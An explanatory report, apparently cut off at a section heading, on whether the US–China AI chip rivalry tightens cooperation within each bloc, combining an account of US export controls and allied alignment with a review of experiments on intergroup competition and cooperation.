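# Does the US–China AI rivalry tighten cooperation within each bloc and stall it between them?

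## The rivalry, the blocs and the question being asked

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments treat each other as rivals in the field. Much of the rivalry concerns hardware. Large AI systems run on specialised chips, and few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted China's purchases of both. The two governments also talk to each other about the dangers of AI.

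On 16 November 2026 (the announcement is dated the 15th) the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power on advanced American chips in third countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, described the rule as closing a loophole in its existing limits on shipping such chips (BIS, 2026). Three days later President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and they discussed AI risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in 2026. In official texts the term does not imply a system that exceeds humans.

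Psychologists and economists have run experiments for decades that may bear on this question. They sort people into groups, give them money, set the groups against each other and record who helps whom. In these experiments, people often do more for their own group when it faces a rival. If governments and firms behave similarly, the AI rivalry should tighten cooperation within each bloc, with US allies supporting common controls and Chinese firms and provinces working together more closely. Cooperation between the blocs should stall, even where both would gain from it.

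On this view, the chip rule is roughly what we would expect from rivals. The Shenzhen talks seem harder to explain at first, though Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. Neither event shows much about cooperation within the blocs, except that the rule will work only if data centres in many other countries comply.

### Public goods, free-riding and parochial cooperation

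Suppose ten households share a private lane full of potholes. Every £100 a household pays into a repair fund buys work worth £30 to each of the ten, or £300 in all. The repaired lane is a public good, meaning a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it.

A household that pays £100 gets only £30 of road repairs from its own payment, so paying leaves it £70 worse off whatever the neighbours do. Yet if all ten households pay, each ends up £200 better off than if nobody does. A household does best by keeping its £100 while the other nine pay, because it then gets £270 of repairs for nothing. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others.

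*Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022), a review of the experiments, defines cooperation in the same terms, as bearing a cost *c* to give others a larger benefit *b*. For a household on the lane, *c* is £70 and *b* is the £270 its payment brings the nine neighbours.

Suppose a second lane round the corner is in the same bad state. The households on the first lane pay to fix their own potholes but not the other lane's, partly out of self-interest, since repairs round the corner wouldn't make their own road smoother. But if a car gets stuck, pushing out a neighbour's takes no more effort than pushing out one from the other lane, and it helps the driver just as much. Somebody who helps only the neighbour shows parochial cooperation, which means cooperating with members of one's own group (the in-group) but not with others (the out-group).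 People favour their own group in this way even when the costs and benefits are equal, although, as De Dreu and colleagues point out, a person who cared only about their own wealth, and expected the same of everyone else, would have no reason to.

Finally, suppose the town council offers a prize for the better-kept lane. The question is how the contest affects how many households pay and how willing drivers are to help a car from the other lane.

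A household could also pay to make the other lane worse, for instance by scattering nails on it. De Dreu and colleagues call this parochial competition, to distinguish it from parochial cooperation. An export control has something of both, since the seller gives up income so that the rival goes without.

### Who makes AI chips, and with what

Hardly any chip company does everything from design to final testing. Nvidia, the American firm whose chips dominate AI, designs them and pays others to manufacture them. Its main manufacturer is TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others). Separate firms may then package and test the chips.

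An AI chip also needs fast memory beside it. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) sit in high-bandwidth memory while the model runs, and that how fast data moves between memory and processor typically determines how large the model can be and how many requests it can serve. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory.

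All of these factories buy their machines from a small set of toolmakers. The most important machines use light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. The previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, prints with light that passes through a film of water. ASML also leads in selling these, with Nikon of Japan a distant second.

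| Stage | Leading firms outside China | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (United States) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Manufacture of processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, YMTC |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon, Canon (Japan) | SMEE |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC |

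China has a company at every stage but falls far short in lithography, where CSIS put domestic production at about 1 percent of the country's needs. China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's machines.

The United States is strong in chip design and in several kinds of chipmaking machine, but no American company sells advanced lithography systems. If the US banned only American tools, Chinese factories could still buy the most critical machines from the Netherlands and, to a lesser extent, Japan. Taiwan matters because a Chinese designer with no access to Nvidia's best chips could try to have its own design manufactured there. South Korea matters because it makes memory chips and because SK Hynix and Samsung run factories in China. CSIS reports that both companies have had one-year waivers to bring in foreign DUV machines.

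If, as Washington argues, keeping advanced chips from China makes all the allies safer, that safety is a public good. A country contributes to it by giving up sales, but benefits even if it keeps selling. The sales at stake are large and uneven. ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025, by CSIS's figures, against roughly 16 percent in the United States. A country that kept selling could also pick up orders that another country's suppliers had to refuse, which trade officials call backfilling. But this argument depends on accepting Washington's view. A government that does not believe the controls make it safer is not free-riding when its companies sell to China, because it sees no public good to contribute to.

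### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a listed product, technology or service goes to a given country, company or use. Officials list each item by its technical properties and give it a code. On the US list, 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. A seller checks whether its product meets a listed description and, if it does, whether the destination or customer means it needs a licence.

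The simpler test is based on destination. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers of advanced AI chips already needed a licence to ship to about 40 countries before the rule of November 2026. The customer test goes further. Sellers also needed a licence to supply any company, anywhere in the world, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or certain other countries, so a Chinese company could not avoid the control by ordering through a subsidiary in a third country. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations to which sellers may not ship specified goods without permission.

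When a sale requires a licence, officials can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions, and what they allow changes with policy. Bessent said that in November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese customers were ordering few.

Many controls apply when an exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, and US rules discourage sellers from deliberately avoiding such knowledge. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) similarly sets out extra checks for foundries and packaging firms that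 handle advanced chips.

Chipmaking machines such as lithography systems need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers for as long as they run. A government that restricts servicing as well as new sales can therefore degrade the machines already in China over time. CSIS expects that an abrupt end to ASML's deliveries or servicing would reduce what CXMT and YMTC can produce. Restricting servicing is often more sensitive than restricting new sales, because it affects equipment that Chinese customers have already paid for.

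The US government has built up its controls in stages. The BIS rule of 7 October 2022, described in the agency's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, among other items. BIS reinforced the rule a year later. In a later announcement, it said the aim was to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. Restricting manufacture depends on companies outside the United States, including ASML in Veldhoven and Tokyo Electron in Tokyo.

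### How US rules reach foreign companies

Normally a government controls what leaves its own territory. The Dutch government decides whether a Dutch machine may go to China, and CSIS notes that EU member states, rather than the EU itself, still hold this power. The United States goes further, applying its controls to American goods anywhere in the world and to foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts.

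The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls further, to goods made abroad with US technology. A memory chip that a South Korean company makes in South Korea may contain no American parts and never pass through an American port. But the company probably designed it with American software, or made it in a factory whose essential machines are products of American technology. If the rule covers both that technology and the chip's destination or customer, US law treats the chip much as if it were made in the United States, and the company needs a licence from Washington to sell it.

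The foreign direct product rule has a very wide potential reach because nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or software. It is actually several rules, and Washington narrows or widens their reach by choosing the products, customers and countries to which they apply. BIS added two in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists new controls on high-bandwidth memory in the same package, and these made the matter urgent for South Korea.

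US officials cannot easily punish a foreign company on foreign soil, but they can fine its American business or cut it off from the US technology it needs to operate. That threat is serious enough to deter most chip firms.

It also makes allies' actions harder to interpret. An ally may match US controls for its own reasons (voluntary alignment) or to avoid a US penalty (coerced alignment). The two can look identical from outside, since the ally blocks the same exports in both cases. Only voluntary alignment closely resembles contributing to a shared good because one wants it.

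### Who belongs to each bloc

In this report, the US-led bloc is the United States and the allies and partners whose cooperation it seeks on AI technology. The Chinese bloc is China and its firms, local governments and partners. Neither bloc has a formal membership list. The US-led bloc includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because the United States needs their cooperation, whether or not they agree with its policy.

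US export law gives some idea of whom Washington trusts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, under the November 2026 rule, chip designers can qualify as "authorized" only if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on list A:1 or A:5, both made up mostly of US allies. Israel, a close US partner by most other measures, is on neither list. Membership of the US bloc is unclear in other cases too. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, out of concern that chips might leak from there to China, even though Thailand is a formal US ally and Singapore has long worked closely with the US military.

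China's side has no equivalent list. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names the countries that US law groups with China for chip controls, among them Afghanistan, Belarus, Cuba, Haiti, Iran and North Korea. These countries are under a US arms embargo, but they are not an AI alliance led by China. China has partners abroad, but nearly all the important work in its AI effort happens within China.

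The US-led bloc consists of sovereign states, while China's consists of firms and provinces under one government. Each of Washington's partners has its own parliament, export law and trade with China to protect. Washington can persuade, pay or threaten them, but they can refuse. Beijing has more direct authority over its firms and provinces. It can fund them, merge them, direct their purchases and dismiss their managers, although they compete with one another and do not always obey. If Chinese firms work together more closely as the rivalry intensifies, government orders may be as good an explanation as the pressure of a common rival.

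Neither government is a single decision-maker, either. In its press release, BIS described its November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency to use about its own rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the phrase as a sign that US agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. The experiments involve individuals who decide for themselves, usually in small groups with equal stakes. That description fits an alliance of very unequal states loosely, and a single state with its provinces and companies even more loosely.

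## How competition between groups changes cooperation inside them

Economists study free-riding with the public-goods game, a simplified version of the repair fund on the shared lane. Each player in a group of *n* people starts a round with an endowment *e* and decides how much of it, *c*, to put into a group project. The experimenter multiplies the group's total contributions, *C*, by a factor *a* and shares the result equally among all the members. Each player earns:

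payoff = *e* − *c* + (*a* × *C*) ÷ *n*

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, put players in groups of four, gave each player 20 money units and doubled whatever they contributed to the group. The doubled amount was split equally among the four, so each unit contributed left the contributor with a net loss of half a unit and gave each teammate half a unit.

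If all four players keep their money, each finishes the round with 20 units. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with 40. But if three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the fourth finishes with 50 and the others with 30. As on the lane, free-riding pays best whatever the others do. The individual's interest conflicts with the group's whenever *a* is greater than one, so contributing helps the group, but less than *n*, so it costs the contributor.

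### Adding a rival group

Researchers have added a rival group to this game under several different rules, which *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* compares. In some experiments, the group that contributes most wins a prize, and in others it earns a higher rate of return on its project.

In Puurtinen and Mappes's experiment, a computer randomly paired groups after the ordinary game and compared their total earnings. The richer group received twice the difference, and the poorer group lost the same amount. A player who contributed an extra unit to the project now got back half a unit from the project and half from the contest, which exactly covered the contribution. The extra unit also earned each teammate a full unit and cost each member of the rival group half a unit.

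All these rules increase the return on contributing. If people then contribute more, they may be responding to the rival or simply to the higher return.

The intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD) avoids this problem. It is a game between two groups in which each contribution costs the giver, helps the giver's group and harms the other group. Goren and Bornstein, in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, define it by three properties:

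1. A player always earns more by withholding a contribution, whatever anyone else does.
2. The members of a group earn more if they all contribute than if none of them does, whatever the other group does.
3. Everyone earns more if nobody in either group contributes than if everybody does.

The version in Weisel and Zultan, in *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, shows how this works. Two teams of three play, and each player has 140 units and a yes-or-no choice. Contributing costs 50 units, adds 30 to the earnings of everyone on the player's own team (the player included) and takes 30 from everyone on the other team:

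payoff = 140 − 50*c* + 30*m* − 30*r*

Here *c* is 1 for a player who contributes and 0 for one who does not, *m* is the number of contributors on the player's own team, and *r* is the number on the rival team. The matching single-group game omits the last term.

| What each member of a team earns | Nobody on the rival team contributes | Everyone on the rival team contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the own team contributes | 140 | 50 |
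| Everyone on the own team contributes | 180 | 90 |

Each team does better by contributing, whatever the other team does. But if both contribute, everyone earns 90 when they could have earned 140. The game is named after the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two players whose best individual choices leave both worse off.

In both the IPD and the single-group game, contributing leaves the player 20 units poorer, so players who care only about their own money shouldn't contribute in either. Players who care about everyone equally should contribute in the single-group game, where each contribution creates wealth, but not in the IPD, where it only moves wealth from one team to the other at a cost of 50. If people contribute more in the IPD, neither selfishness nor general goodwill can easily explain it.

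### The first results

In 1994 Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef reported such an increase. They recruited 90 male students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave them five shekels each and did not let them talk. Thirty students played the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD) in teams of three. A student who contributed his five shekels raised the bonus of each member of his team, including himself, by three shekels and lowered each rival's bonus by three. The other 60 students played single-group versions with the same incentives, half for higher payoffs and half for lower ones.

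Dengler and Mahl's seminar presentation on the experiment, *Experimentvorstellung*, gives average contribution scores of 5.47 in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma and 2.37 and 3.07 in the two single-group games. Students with a rival team were about twice as ready to contribute. The two single-group scores did not differ significantly, so the size of the payoffs probably mattered little. However, only 30 people faced a rival team, and all were men at one university.

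Puurtinen and Mappes used a larger sample, 192 students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Everyone played ten rounds of the ordinary public-goods game and ten rounds with competition, and half of them played the competitive rounds first. The computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge.

Average earnings over ten rounds were 251 units without competition and 333 with it. Each player received 200 units in total, and average earnings rose by one unit for every unit the average player contributed. Players must therefore have contributed about a quarter of their money in the ordinary game and about two-thirds under competition. Contributions fell from round to round in the ordinary game, as they usually do, but stayed nearly constant under competition.

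The effect is large, but competition also cut the cost of contributing from half a unit to nothing. Someone who cared even slightly about their teammates, and not at all about the rivals, now had reason to give everything. Puurtinen and Mappes explain the result partly this way, saying that competition aligns the individual's interest with the group's.

Later experiments with similar designs had similar results. In *Between-group competition elicits within-group cooperation in children*, Majolo and Maréchal (2017) tested 120 children aged three to ten in groups of four and found that they gave more to the others in their group when the groups were competing. *Cooperation and group similarity in children and young adults in the UK* reports that young adults shared an average of 15.0 units with their group under competition and 8.8 without it.

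Competition seems to motivate people whether they have just won or lost. *The effect of intergroup competition outcome on ingroup cooperation* (2024) describes an experiment in which men played two rounds against a rival group. Both winners and losers of the first round cooperated more in the second.

Contributions can rise even further when groups have more to lose. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, removed the lowest-earning groups from the game, and contributions became very high. As in the Finnish experiment, though, the players had a new financial reason to contribute, since a removed group could earn nothing more.

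### Comparison without conflict

If rivalry itself makes people more cooperative, it should do so even when the other group cannot affect their earnings. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, tested this with 216 students at the University of Erfurt in Germany. The students played 20 rounds in fixed groups and each had 12 tokens per round. Each token a student contributed earned every member of their group 0.7 units in groups of three and 0.4 units in groups of four.

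After every round, all players learned their own group's average contribution. The only difference between the treatments was that some players also learned the average of another group, which was playing the same game separately. Nobody could win a prize or lose money because of what the other group did.

Players who could see the other group's average contributed about 40 percent more than those who could not. In groups of three, contributions averaged 5.52 tokens (46 percent of the endowment) with the comparison and 3.98 tokens (33 percent) without it. In groups of four, they averaged 4.07 tokens (34 percent) with it and 2.73 tokens (23 percent) without it. The difference was not significant in the first round, before anyone had seen a figure from the other group. It grew later, mainly because contributions fell less among players who could make the comparison. In groups of three with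 a comparison group, contributions did not fall significantly.

Böhm and Rockenbach also found that when players saw their group's average contribution trailing the other group's, they raised their next contribution by about 0.28 tokens for every token of the gap. When their group was ahead, they cut it by about 0.15 tokens for every token of the lead. Because players reacted more strongly to being behind, the comparison sustained contributions overall.

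Böhm and Rockenbach conclude that players wanted their group to stay ahead, but imitation might also explain part of the pattern. A player who sees another group give more learns that a higher level is possible, and may take it as a standard without wishing to beat anyone. Players also gave less when their group was ahead, which fits imitation at least as well as a wish to win. Whichever motive was at work, it operated without any change in payoffs.

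### Is the rival necessary?

Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, argue that experiments with prizes usually introduce a rival and a threshold at the same time. The threshold is a total contribution above which everyone in the group receives something extra. Players might contribute to get their group over it, without caring whether another group loses.

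To separate the two, Jordan and colleagues ran four studies with 2,828 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants were placed in groups of ten, and each decided once how many of their 30 units, worth a cent apiece, to contribute. The experimenters doubled all contributions and divided them equally among the group, so contributors got back only a fifth of each unit they gave.

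In the control condition, groups played only this game. In the competition condition, two groups were matched, and the one that contributed more won an extra 10 units per member while the other won no prize. In the "social threshold" condition, a group won the same prize if it beat an earlier group's total, and the earlier group's earnings did not change. From the second study on, Jordan and colleagues added a "non-social threshold" condition, in which the group had to beat a randomly chosen number instead of another group's total.

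| Share of endowment contributed | Control | Competition | Social threshold | Non-social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 52% | 65% | 70% | not included |
| Study 2 | 54% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| Study 3 | 59% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| Study 4 | 58% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

In every study, people contributed more under competition than in the control condition, as earlier researchers had found. But they contributed just as much when they only had to pass a threshold, whether or not another group had set it.

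The third and fourth studies dealt with two possible objections. In the second study, Jordan and colleagues had told everyone except the control groups to expect a threshold of around 200 units out of a possible 300, and that number might have encouraged people to give. So in the third study they told the control groups that groups typically contributed about 200 units. The gap between the control and the other conditions remained. In the fourth study they replaced the money prize with a label, "gold-star contributor", and the pattern was the same.

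A study can miss a difference because it was too small. Jordan and colleagues pooled their data and calculated that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 4.84 percentage points between competition and the two other thresholds combined. Competition raised contributions by about 13 to 18 points over control in the four studies, so any additional effect of rivalry was probably much smaller than that. In a separate statistical test, the odds were roughly 18 to 1 in favour of no difference.

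The studies are good evidence that a prize contest can raise contributions without any special psychology of rivalry, but they do not show that people were simply trying to maximize their earnings. A player who contributed five units lost four on balance, so a prize of 10 was worth pursuing only if those five units had more than a 40 percent chance of changing the result, which is unlikely in a group of ten. A player who contributed 15 units lost 12 on balance, which was more than the prize was worth even if the contribution was certain to change the result. Yet people facing a threshold gave about 21 units on average, and they gave as much when the prize was only a label. They seem to have cared about reaching the target, or about helping their group reach it, beyond what they stood to earn.

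In *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, a published reply to a paper with the same main title, Majolo and Romero (2018) object that competition always involves a threshold. A male red deer's chances of mating depend on how his antlers compare with those of his opponents, so their antlers set the threshold he has to pass. Majolo and Romero argue that if competition and thresholds always occur together in nature, separating them in a laboratory reveals little about how cooperation evolved.

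This is a reasonable point about evolution, but the practical finding still holds. Even if every rival creates a threshold, in these studies a threshold worked equally well without a rival. A group that wants more cooperation from its members may need only a shared target that they believe they can reach.

Jordan and colleagues' explanation is less complete for the other experiments. In the IPD, each contribution changes earnings by the same amount, and there is no prize for passing a particular total. Böhm and Rockenbach also offered no prize. Jordan and colleagues suggest that players in comparison experiments may have been pursuing status or reputation, an implicit prize, but they did not test this. Their participants were also strangers who made one decision for a few cents, so they had little chance to develop any real feeling about the other group.

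### Why people contribute more

The simplest explanation for the increase in cooperation is that competition changes the payoffs, and this probably accounts for much of the increase in games with prizes or transfers. It cannot explain the increase that Bornstein and Ben-Yossef found, because contributing cost their players the same with or without a rival group. In *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, Bornstein and Erev (1994) reviewed three experiments and concluded that at least part of the increase came from motivation rather than the structure of the game.

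A rival could also raise contributions just by making players more confident that their teammates will contribute. Many players are conditional cooperators, who give if they think their teammates will. Böhm and Rockenbach found that players who had contributed more than their teammates cut back in the next round, while those who had contributed less gave more. According to Dengler and Mahl, players with a rival in Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's experiment expected more of their teammates to contribute. But people often assume that others will choose as they did, so these players may have expected more contributions because they had already decided to contribute.

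In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated how strategies for giving and returning favours might evolve over many generations. Neither repeated dealings within a group nor competition between groups reliably sustained cooperation alone, but the two together often did. When the simulations combined them, people evolved to return favours generously within their group and sparingly outside it. The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment in Papua New Guinea. Their work suggests where such habits might have come from, but they did not measure how much a new rival changes people's behaviour today.

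Reciprocity could also work between the groups, if players contribute to hit back at rivals they expect to attack. Weisel and Zultan designed an experiment to distinguish this motive from group identity, the sense that what happens to the group happens to oneself. They recruited 444 people in Jena, Germany, and added a one-sided version of the IPD, in which one team's contributions harmed the other but not the reverse. The team that could not do harm would have reason to contribute more than usual if a threat strengthens group identity, but not if people contribute to hit back.

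Weisel and Zultan also described the same game, with identical payoffs, in two ways. Some players saw a table that linked their earnings to the number of contributors on each team, which made the game look like a contest between groups. Others read how each contribution affected each person.

| Share of players who contributed | Described in terms of groups | Described in terms of individuals |
|---|---|---|
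| Single group, no threat | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Each team can harm the other (IPD) | 41.7% | 22.2% |
| Own team can be harmed but cannot harm | 60.4% | 26.3% |
| Own team can harm but cannot be harmed | 37.5% | 43.9% |

When the description emphasised groups, the players who could not retaliate contributed most. This is evidence for group identity rather than retaliation as the main motive. When the description emphasised individuals, the same threat made people less willing to contribute. Weisel and Zultan infer that people support their group when they see it as the target, and look after themselves when they feel personally threatened. They had not predicted that people would become less willing to contribute, so that finding needs a fresh test.

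The table also shows that the original IPD effect did not reappear. When the game was described much as Bornstein and Ben-Yossef had described it, 41.7 percent contributed in the IPD and 38.3 percent in the single-group game, which is not a significant difference. Having a rival group clearly raised contributions only among people who were generous in a separate set of money decisions. Weisel and Zultan suggest that the Israeli students of the 1990s may have included more such people than their own German sample, which is plausible but hard to check now.

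Group identity need not depend on having an enemy. Jordan and colleagues asked participants how happy they would be if a member of their own group won or lost money in a future study. People in all the threshold conditions, with or without a rival, felt more warmly towards their group than people in the control condition. Competition differed from the other thresholds only in making people care less about members of other groups.

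Anger at free-riders is another possible explanation for why people cooperate more when their group competes. After Puurtinen and Mappes's students had played both games, they rated from 0 to 100 how angry they had felt at teammates who gave less than they did. Anger was 14.2 points higher under competition. Guilt at having earned more than one's teammates was generally low, but it was also 4.9 points higher under competition.

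These feelings could help sustain cooperation where people can shame or punish one another. Böhm and Rockenbach cite earlier experiments in which conflict with another group made people more willing to punish free-riders at their own expense. In the Finnish experiment, however, the players were anonymous, met new teammates in every round and could not punish anyone, so a player's anger could not have frightened others into contributing. Guilt, or the wish to avoid it, might have influenced a player's own choices, but the students reported their anger and guilt only after they had finished playing. They may have been angrier under competition because they were contributing more and so had more to resent.

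### When the effect appears and when it fades

Competition between groups raises contributions most reliably when it also makes contributing more worthwhile, through a prize, a transfer from the losers or the threat of elimination. Most experiments with such rules found an increase, among both children and adults and in several countries. Evidence from real conflicts is less consistent. Jordan and colleagues cite field experiments conducted around sectarian riots in Northern Ireland as an exception to the usual finding.

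When contributing remains costly, the effect may not last. In *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, Bornstein, Winter and Goren had people play 40 rounds of either the IPD or a matching single-group game. At first the IPD players cooperated more, but their contributions fell and the difference disappeared. Bornstein and colleagues attribute this to learning: players tried keeping their money and found that they earned more. Contributions held up under competition in Puurtinen and Mappes's experiment, but contributing cost those players nothing, so they could not learn that keeping their money earned them more. That game also ran for only ten rounds.

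In the British experiment, young adults also shared more when everyone in their group was alike, averaging 12.8 units compared with 10.8 when everyone was different. Competition had a much larger effect than similarity, but the groups were small and their members all had the same amount to give.

Talking within the group can matter more than any of this. Goren and Bornstein divided 120 students at the Hebrew University into teams of three and had them play 60 rounds of the IPD. Before each round, half the teams could talk briefly among themselves but not with their rivals. The teams that talked contributed 63 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those that did not.

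Outcomes varied widely around the 63 percent average. At first, discussion mostly helped the teams organise against each other. In three of the ten sessions with discussion, both teams then moved towards full contribution, the most expensive outcome for everyone. In four others, both teams eventually stopped contributing and kept their money. That would have been a failure of cooperation in an ordinary public-goods game, but in the IPD it was the best joint result for the six players.

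## How people treat the other group in the experiments

In the IPD, a player cannot help teammates without harming rivals, so when contributions rise, we can't tell whether players want their own side to do well or the other side to do badly. The difference matters when applying the experiments to rival governments. A government that mainly wants to protect its own people can make a deal with its rival whenever the deal benefits them, but a government that wants the rival to suffer may refuse the same deal.

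### A way to help without harming

In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv separated the desire to help one's own group from the desire to hurt the other group by adding an option to the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD). In their game, the IPD-MD ("maximizing difference"), players can keep their money or give it to either of two pools. Both pools help the player's own group by the same amount, but one also takes money from the other group.

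In the usual version for groups of three, each player starts with ten tokens:

- A token that a player keeps earns that player 2 shekels.
- A token in the harmless pool earns 1 shekel for each of the three members of the group, including the giver.
- A token in the harmful pool also earns each member 1 shekel, and takes 1 shekel from each of the three rivals.

Giving a token to either pool costs the giver a net 1 shekel, so a selfish player keeps all ten. The group earns 3 shekels from a token given to either pool, but only 2 from a token its owner keeps. The harmful pool's only extra benefit to the group is therefore a wider lead over its rivals.

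If all six players keep their tokens, each earns 20 shekels. If all six give everything to the harmless pool, each earns 30. If all six give everything to the harmful pool, each gains 30 from teammates and loses 30 to rivals, ending up with nothing.

The extra option makes people's choices easier to interpret. A player who keeps money in the IPD may be selfish or may dislike hurting the other team, but a harmless way to contribute removes the second reason. Researchers call giving to the harmless pool "in-group love" and giving to the harmful pool "out-group hate". The second label is rather strong, since a player may choose the harmful pool only to finish ahead of the other team.

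Very few people chose to harm the other group when they could help their own without doing so. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, report that contributions to a pool that helped the group at its rivals' expense were about 30 percent when Halevy and colleagues offered no harmless alternative. When they also offered a pool that helped the group without harming its rivals, contributions to the harmful pool were about 6 percent, and total contributions were higher. Apparently, some people who had been unwilling to help their group at the rivals' expense were willing to help it when the rivals weren't harmed.

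This was unexpected under social identity theory, an influential psychological account of group behaviour. It holds that people want their group to compare well with others and will give up some absolute gain to get further ahead. In the IPD-MD, participants could get further ahead without giving up anything, and still mostly declined. The students in Böhm and Rockenbach's experiment did care how their group compared with another, since they gave more when it fell behind. But wanting to catch up doesn't seem to imply wanting to make the other group worse off.

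Halevy and colleagues also let some groups talk among themselves before playing, and those groups gave more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one. In Goren and Bornstein's earlier experiment, talk within teams sharply raised contributions that hurt the other team, but players had no other way to help their teammates. Halevy and colleagues' result suggests that discussion mainly made people more willing to support their own team.

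A grudge has no time to develop when strangers make only one decision. In a second experiment, published in 2012, Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein had groups of three play repeatedly, some after a peaceful start and others after a conflict. They created the conflict by offering only the harmful pool for a number of rounds before adding the harmless one. Even players with this history mostly chose the harmless pool once they could. Across the two experiments, only about 4 to 6 percent went to the harmful pool.

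Still, the experimenters had created these groups. The players had no shared history with their teammates and no reason to dislike the other group beyond what had happened in the laboratory, which may be why they did so little harm.

### Football fans

Weisel and Böhm tested this objection on people who already had rivals. They recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs through fan websites and mailing lists. Borussia Dortmund and Schalke are bitter local rivals, as are Köln and Leverkusen. Fans in the other pairings are not especially hostile to each other.

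Weisel and Böhm told each fan that they were in a group of three supporters of the same club, facing three supporters of a named club, which could be the historic rival, a club with no particular rivalry, or the fan's own club. Each fan then made one decision in one of three games. A fan could keep €40 or give it up so that each of the three group members, including the giver, received €20. These stakes had the same proportions as in the token game.

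Two of the games were the IPD and the IPD-MD. The third was new and let fans help the rival group instead of harming it. A fan who contributed could benefit only their own group or, at the same cost, also give €20 to each of the three rivals. Helping both groups turned €40 into €120, and the giver's own group received the same amount either way.

| What fans chose | Kept the money | Helped own group, harmed rivals | Helped own group only | Helped both groups |
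|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 42% | 58% | not offered | not offered |
| IPD-MD | 21% | 23% | 56% | not offered |
| Version with help | 12% | not offered | 35% | 53% |

As in the laboratory, more people contributed when they could do so without hurting anyone. But 23 percent of the fans in the IPD-MD chose to harm the other group, about four times the share in the earlier experiments. People in real groups are evidently more willing to harm another group than people in groups that an experimenter has just formed.

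It is less clear that these fans acted out of hatred, because they chose the harmful pool about as often against fellow supporters of their club as against supporters of its worst enemy. The estimate is imprecise, so there could still be a moderate difference. Some fans may have just wanted to win, and others may have misread the options, which appeared on the screen without names.

Enmity made a clear difference when people chose whether to help the other group. Of the fans who faced their club's historic rival in the new game, 60 percent contributed only to their own group. They turned down a chance to give three people €20 each at no cost to themselves or their teammates.

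These fans helped their own group and left the other alone. The same choice, with the same effect in euros, counts as restraint in the IPD-MD. Weisel and Böhm count it as out-group hate in the new game because the fans could have helped the rivals for free. Indifference could also lead to this choice, but it wouldn't explain why people made it more often against a club they disliked.

The experiment has some limits. Only six participants, drawn at random, received the money their decisions had earned, so each decision had only a small chance of affecting a payment. Of the 274 who gave their gender, 14 percent were women. The participants were also committed fans, a third of whom went to every home game. Weisel and Böhm approached them through their clubs, which probably reminded them of the rivalry.

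### Political parties and the moral exception

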